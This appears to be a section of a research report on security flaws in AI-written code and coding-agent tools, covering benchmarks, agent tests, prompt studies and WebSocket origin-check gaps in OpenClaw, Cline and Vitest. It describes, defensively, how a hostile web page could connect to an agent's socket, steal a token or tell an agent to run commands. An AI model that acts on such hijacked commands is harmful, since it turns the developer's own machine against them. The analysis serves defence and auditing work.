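*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary tests can miss. The researchers collected 150 real vulnerabilities and, for each, wrote functional tests that check whether the software does its job and security tests that try the attack. They kept a vulnerability only if the flawed code passed all the functional tests and failed the security tests.

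They then asked six AI coding agents to write the missing code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the results passed the functional tests, but only 16.4% to 25.1% passed both sets of tests.

Weak testing explains why the gaps went unnoticed in almost every case, but it doesn't explain why the developers left out the controls in the first place. OpenClaw's guessing limit is a partial exception. Its developers had exempted local connections on purpose, so a test based on their own rules would have passed.

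### Code written by AI without review

Moltbook is the clearest case of missing controls in AI-written code, since its founder said he wrote none of the code. The Lovable sites are also examples. OX Security says OpenClaw's developers used AI tools for much of their code and encouraged contributors to do the same. It is unclear whether AI wrote the faulty parts of Claude Code's extensions, MCP Inspector or Cline's board.

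Coding agents make the same kind of mistake. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which the security company DryRun asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini to build an online racing game and gave them no security guidance. All three agents wrote a working login check for ordinary web requests but didn't apply it to the game's WebSocket, which is almost exactly the gap AutoGen Studio had.

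The agents also wrote code to limit repeated requests but never connected it to the game. DryRun sells code review software and used its own product to find the flaws, and three versions of one game are a small sample. But agents from three different companies made the same mistakes.

Agents tend to add the checks that people ask for. In Ong and Vikati's experiment, the prompts required that users see only their own records, and the agents usually complied. The prompts did not mention a limit on login attempts, and none of the twelve applications had one. OpenClaw's gateway also lacked this limit for local connections.

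This is a particular problem for access rules. A coding agent can recognise a dangerous database command from the code, but it can't determine from the code alone whether a shop's staff should see every customer's invoices. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on a policy nobody had stated. Broken access control was also the largest category in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, where it affected 64% of the applications.

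Explicit security instructions help. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications twice, once from a plain prompt and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. One requirement was that users may act only on their own data.

| Result | Plain prompt | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
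| Scanner findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about outside packages | 198 | 344 |

The added paragraph cut findings by about a third, mostly in settings such as security headers, but nobody confirmed that the findings were real vulnerabilities. The agents also installed roughly twice as many outside packages to meet the requirements, and some added login packages to applications that had no user accounts. The experiment is good evidence that asking for security helps, but weaker evidence that agents then get access rules right.

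*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) reports that a vague request for a "secure and clean" login system brought only modest gains, and models still did not consistently add limits on password guessing. Detailed requirements worked better, and repeated requests for improvements worked better still.

Human review can catch security controls that the agent leaves out, but many people don't check for them. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers watched 14 people code with an AI assistant. One participant noticed that the assistant's code took a user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile. Another asked the assistant about further risks and learned of one. The other twelve either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

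These studies don't compare AI with human programmers on the same tasks. Every vulnerability in Wu and colleagues' benchmark came from an existing project, so the original developers had also written insecure code. The researchers also favoured difficult cases, so the success rate on everyday code is probably higher than 25%. In an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, cited by Andročec, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think it was secure.

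AI coding is therefore a plausible cause at Moltbook and on the Lovable sites, where people published code they had not checked. For the other cases, there is too little evidence to say.

### Do newer models do better?

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found that newer versions of a model usually write safer code than older ones. The study tested 32 models, spanning three generations from each of seven companies, on 119 short programming tasks. In every family, the newest generation wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the first did. But no family closed the gap between working code and secure code, and the newest models from Google and OpenAI were worse than earlier ones at avoiding some memory and number-handling errors.

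Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* seems to contradict this. The company, which sells code security software, has tested more than 100 models over four years and reports an average pass rate of 56%, with no improvement. The best model in its 2026 tests, GPT-5.5, passed 68%.

Both results could be true. Santos de Moura and colleagues followed successive models from the same company, while Veracode averaged all the models it tested. That average could stay flat if weaker new models offset the gains of the best ones. The two studies also used different tasks.

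Neither result is much evidence about the controls missing here. Each of the 119 tasks is to write a single function, and typical weaknesses include letting an attacker forge a log entry. A model could improve at those tasks without learning to require a login on a WebSocket. In Wu and colleagues' test of larger tasks, published in October 2026, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure only a quarter of the time.

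### Do more advisories mean worse software?

OpenClaw's 470 advisories might only reflect how many people were looking for flaws. A project with hundreds of thousands of users attracts researchers who want to find a notable flaw and companies that want publicity for their products. An obscure assistant with the same mistakes could have no advisories.

The total also depends on what people count. Pirch and colleagues reported just over 100 CVE records for OpenClaw in May, although the Texas A&M researchers had already collected 470 advisories by mid-April. Many advisories never receive a CVE number. A project that publishes an advisory for each fix will look worse than one that fixes flaws without announcing them.

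The objection is valid for advisory counts, so the 470 advisories can't show that OpenClaw was less secure than its competitors. They are better evidence of where OpenClaw's own weaknesses were, though researchers may have paid extra attention to the gateway after the first reports.

Pirch and colleagues' comparison avoids much of this problem because every agent faced the same set of attacks, regardless of its popularity. OpenClaw did worst there too, partly because it has more features to attack, but those features are part of what its users run.

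Scrutiny also can't explain away a specific flaw. Cline's board accepted commands from any website, whether or not anyone had noticed.

### The same flaw in older software

Developers of conventional software have made the same WebSocket mistake. GCVE's list of such flaws includes a virtual reality program, a chart server and IBM business software.

| Software | Purpose | What a hostile page could do | Published severity |
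|---|---|---|---|
| Next.js | Framework for websites | Exchange messages with a developer's test server | Low |
| Bokeh | Interactive charts | Read data and change charts | Moderate |
| Nginx UI | Control panel for a web server | Connect as a logged-in administrator | Medium |
| Vitest | Testing tool for programmers | Run commands | Critical |
| XSOverlay | Desktop windows in virtual reality | Run commands | Critical |
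| Cline Kanban | Task board for coding agents | Tell an agent to run commands | Critical |

Some of these projects had a check that failed in an unusual way. Browsers report the origin of certain isolated pages as `null`. From version 16.0.1, Next.js let these pages connect to its test server even if the developer had set a list of permitted origins. Version 16.1.7 fixed this by checking `null` against the same rules as any other origin.

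So the error also occurs in software other than agents. What an attacker gains depends on what the program behind the socket can do. A hostile page that connects to a Bokeh server can reach the charts and their data, while one that connects to a coding agent can reach nearly everything the developer can.

A missing check can be just as severe in software that isn't an agent. Vitest's severity ratings match Cline's on every measure, because a page that connected to Vitest could edit a test file and then run it. Few chart servers or log viewers can edit and run code, but a coding agent needs to do both. A missing check is therefore much more likely to be critical in an agent than in web software generally.

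The developers of agent tools also had a recent warning. The Vitest advisory appeared on 4 February 2025, four months before Anthropic fixed Claude Code's extensions and more than a year before Cline's flaw became public. All three tools run on programmers' own computers.

### Automated auditing

An automated audit by depthfirst found the flaw that let a web page steal OpenClaw's token. The audit system followed the gateway address through three source files. The code in each file looked safe alone, so a reviewer reading one file at a time could have missed the problem. A depthfirst researcher then found the missing origin check and combined the two flaws into a full attack.

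Simpler scanners often miss flaws like these because they search for known patterns, and a missing check leaves no pattern to find. Ong and Vikati ran several such scanners on their twelve applications and got no findings, although some of the applications had failed the researchers' own attack tests. OX Security, by contrast, counted more than 100 uses of `eval`, a function that runs text as code, in OpenClaw. Each use is a place to look for a flaw, but the count doesn't show whether an attacker could reach any of them.

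Attackers can use the same tools, and because OpenClaw's code is public, they can audit it without asking the maintainers. Ong and Vikati note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found previously unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and FFmpeg, a widely used video program. A criminal with a similar model could look for flaws in agent tools.

Developers can audit their code before they release it. DryRun recommends scanning every proposed change as well as the finished program, because risk compounds as developers add features. It also advises teams to review security during planning, since many flaws in its test began with design decisions. Once the code is public, a fix helps only the people who install it. OX Security expected most OpenClaw users to stay on the version they first downloaded, and attackers can compare the old and new code to see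 what the maintainers fixed.

Automated tools could also give maintainers more reports than they can read. By the end of April, OpenClaw's team had closed more than half of the reports it had received as invalid. It is unclear how many of those came from automated audits, but somebody had to assess each one while real flaws waited to be fixed.
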